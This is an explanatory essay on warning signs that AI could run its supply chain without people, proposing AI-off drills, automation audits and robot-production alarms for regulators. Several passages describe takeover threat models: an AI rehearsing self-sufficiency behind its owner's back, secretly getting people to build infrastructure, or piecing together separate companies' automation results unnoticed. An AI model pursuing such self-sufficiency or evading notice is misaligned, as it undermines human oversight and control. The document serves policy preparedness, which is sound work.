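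The share of robot parts made without people is a practical measure of the NASA group's closure. A robot maker that examined only its own assembly line would report much too high a figure. Suppose parts go through five stages, from the mine to the finished joint, and a random 10 percent of them need a person at each stage. Only 59 percent would be made entirely without people. For an accurate figure, auditors would have to trace each part back to its raw materials, and many suppliers would refuse to let them. The share also counts a screw the same as a chip, so it could be very high while robots still could not make any of the electronics.

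### Running services with AI switched off

One sign to watch is how long people could manage without AI. To measure this, a regulator could order a hospital, a water company or a payment network to turn off its AI systems for a day and record how much of the service continued. Longer drills would show more, since a hospital might cope for a day by postponing operations that it couldn't postpone for a month.

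Ordinary software failures give some idea of what losing access to AI would be like. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Hospitals postponed procedures and airlines canceled thousands of flights, but most organizations recovered within days because their staff could fix the machines by hand and knew how to work on paper. Whether they could manage without AI in ten years depends on whether their staff still have those skills.

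Drills with AI switched off can give a falsely good result while experienced staff remain. A power company might pass every year because the same five people remember how to balance the grid by hand, then fail when they retire. Testing one organization at a time can also mislead, because a hospital with its AI switched off can still order drugs from a supplier whose AI is running. In a general shutdown, the supplier would struggle too. Regulators could reduce both errors by choosing staff at random and switching off AI across a region's suppliers at the same time, although the public would probably accept a regional shutdown only rarely.

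### Why the threshold could pass unnoticed

An owner learns how much people contribute only by removing them. If a chip factory would make 5 percent of its usual output without staff, finding this out would mean losing 95 percent of production, and no manager would try it. Cotra expects adequacy to be hard to spot for a similar reason. Parity is just as hard to see, because it compares two situations that nobody has any reason to create. Only supremacy would show up in normal business, when companies began to earn more by sending people home, and by then a strike would put no pressure on them.

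METR's researchers spent months investigating a single company, Anthropic, with unusual access, and their estimate of the speedup still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi, the size of the estimate surprised METR's own team. An estimate for the whole production stack would be even less precise, because its mines and power grids belong to thousands of companies in many countries.

Cotra expects an ambiguous period around the threshold. Some of the remaining human jobs might exist only because a contract or safety rule requires them, while others might look trivial but prove necessary when a machine stops. Experts with the same data could therefore disagree for years about whether AI still needs people.

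Vague terms also make forecasts harder to interpret. thezvi quotes Lifland's worry that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, and a reply asking what would follow if people had already lost it three months earlier. An OpenAI employee complained that some people use "losing control" to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Planned Obsolescence estimates that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition of "powerful AI" can double or triple the time until their median date.

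Unplanned absences could provide some of the missing evidence. When a strike, storm or epidemic keeps staff away from an automated plant, the owner loses output anyway, so it would add little expense to record what the machines did, which faults stopped them and how long each fault would have taken to fix. Those records would be better evidence than a company's own estimate.

### Whether people would notice a rehearsal

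AI Impacts is more hopeful because it expects people to notice if an AI practiced running its own supply chain. Digging quartz, growing crystals, etching chips and replacing transformers takes machines that people can see and electricity that utilities can measure. Cotra similarly suggests watching for steps toward self-sufficiency, since a current model that tried to take over the world would be trying to become more self-sufficient. Such steps might include orders for chips, solar panels or robots that no customer seems to want.

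This works best against a single AI system acting behind its owner's back, and less well if companies do the rehearsing for profit. TSMC might run one production area without staff, a utility might do the same with a solar farm, and a mining company might remove its last drivers. Each would announce its result, and people would see every step without noticing that the steps added up to a complete chain. An AI could later combine what the companies had learned. It could also use people without their knowledge. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others that Cotra cites, the AI secretly gets people to build infrastructure for it.

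Practice in simulation would leave fewer traces, but AI systems would still need to check what they learned against real machines. Simulations would be least reliable for wear, dirt and unusual faults, which cause much of the repair work, so some physical rehearsal seems hard to avoid.

Governments could run rehearsals themselves. For a fab that loses $4 billion of its value a year, a week without output would waste about $77 million, plus the cost of any wafers that spoiled in the machines. That is expensive but affordable for a public test. The objection is that rehearsing the whole chain would give AI systems the experience they lacked. Testing one plant at a time, and choosing plants that do not supply each other, would provide much of the same information with less risk, although the data from each test could still be used to train AI systems.

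### Which signs would come early enough

To prepare, a government needs signs that change several years before the threshold. Total headcount would probably change too late if Cotra is right that many jobs will disappear at once. The share of parts made without people and the number of days a fab runs unstaffed would also change late, because robots would first have to learn the delicate work done at fabs and parts suppliers.

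Production of humanoid robots should rise earlier, since factories need years to build a large fleet. The table assumes that production grows at a constant rate from its 2025 level and that no robots wear out.

| | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output passes 100,000 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Yearly output passes 1 million | 2031 | 2028 |
| Total built passes 30 million | 2035 | 2031 |

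An alarm set at 1 million robots a year would give three or four years' notice of a fleet roughly as large as Cotra's guess at the present human workforce. An alarm at 100,000 would give about four years' notice in the fast case and seven in the slow one, but would be more likely to go off for robots that turned out to be useless. Requiring both output above 100,000 and buyers' reports of several months between repairs would reduce false alarms. If both conditions were met, Lee's main objection would no longer apply and governments would have good reason to act. The combined alarm would give no warning of a biological route, which might need few humanoids or none.

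The headcount survey is worth starting now, even though the total may not fall until late. The first edition would show which jobs nobody had automated and which inputs depended on only a few dozen experts. Later editions could record how quickly robots learned those jobs, long before robots were doing enough of them to reduce the total.

Reliance on AI could weaken people's position before any of the robot measures changed, because hospitals and payment companies can adopt software in months. Drills with AI switched off would therefore give the earliest usable warning. A regulator could start them with existing staff, and a poor result would show whether the remedy was more training, more stored supplies, or less work handed to AI.
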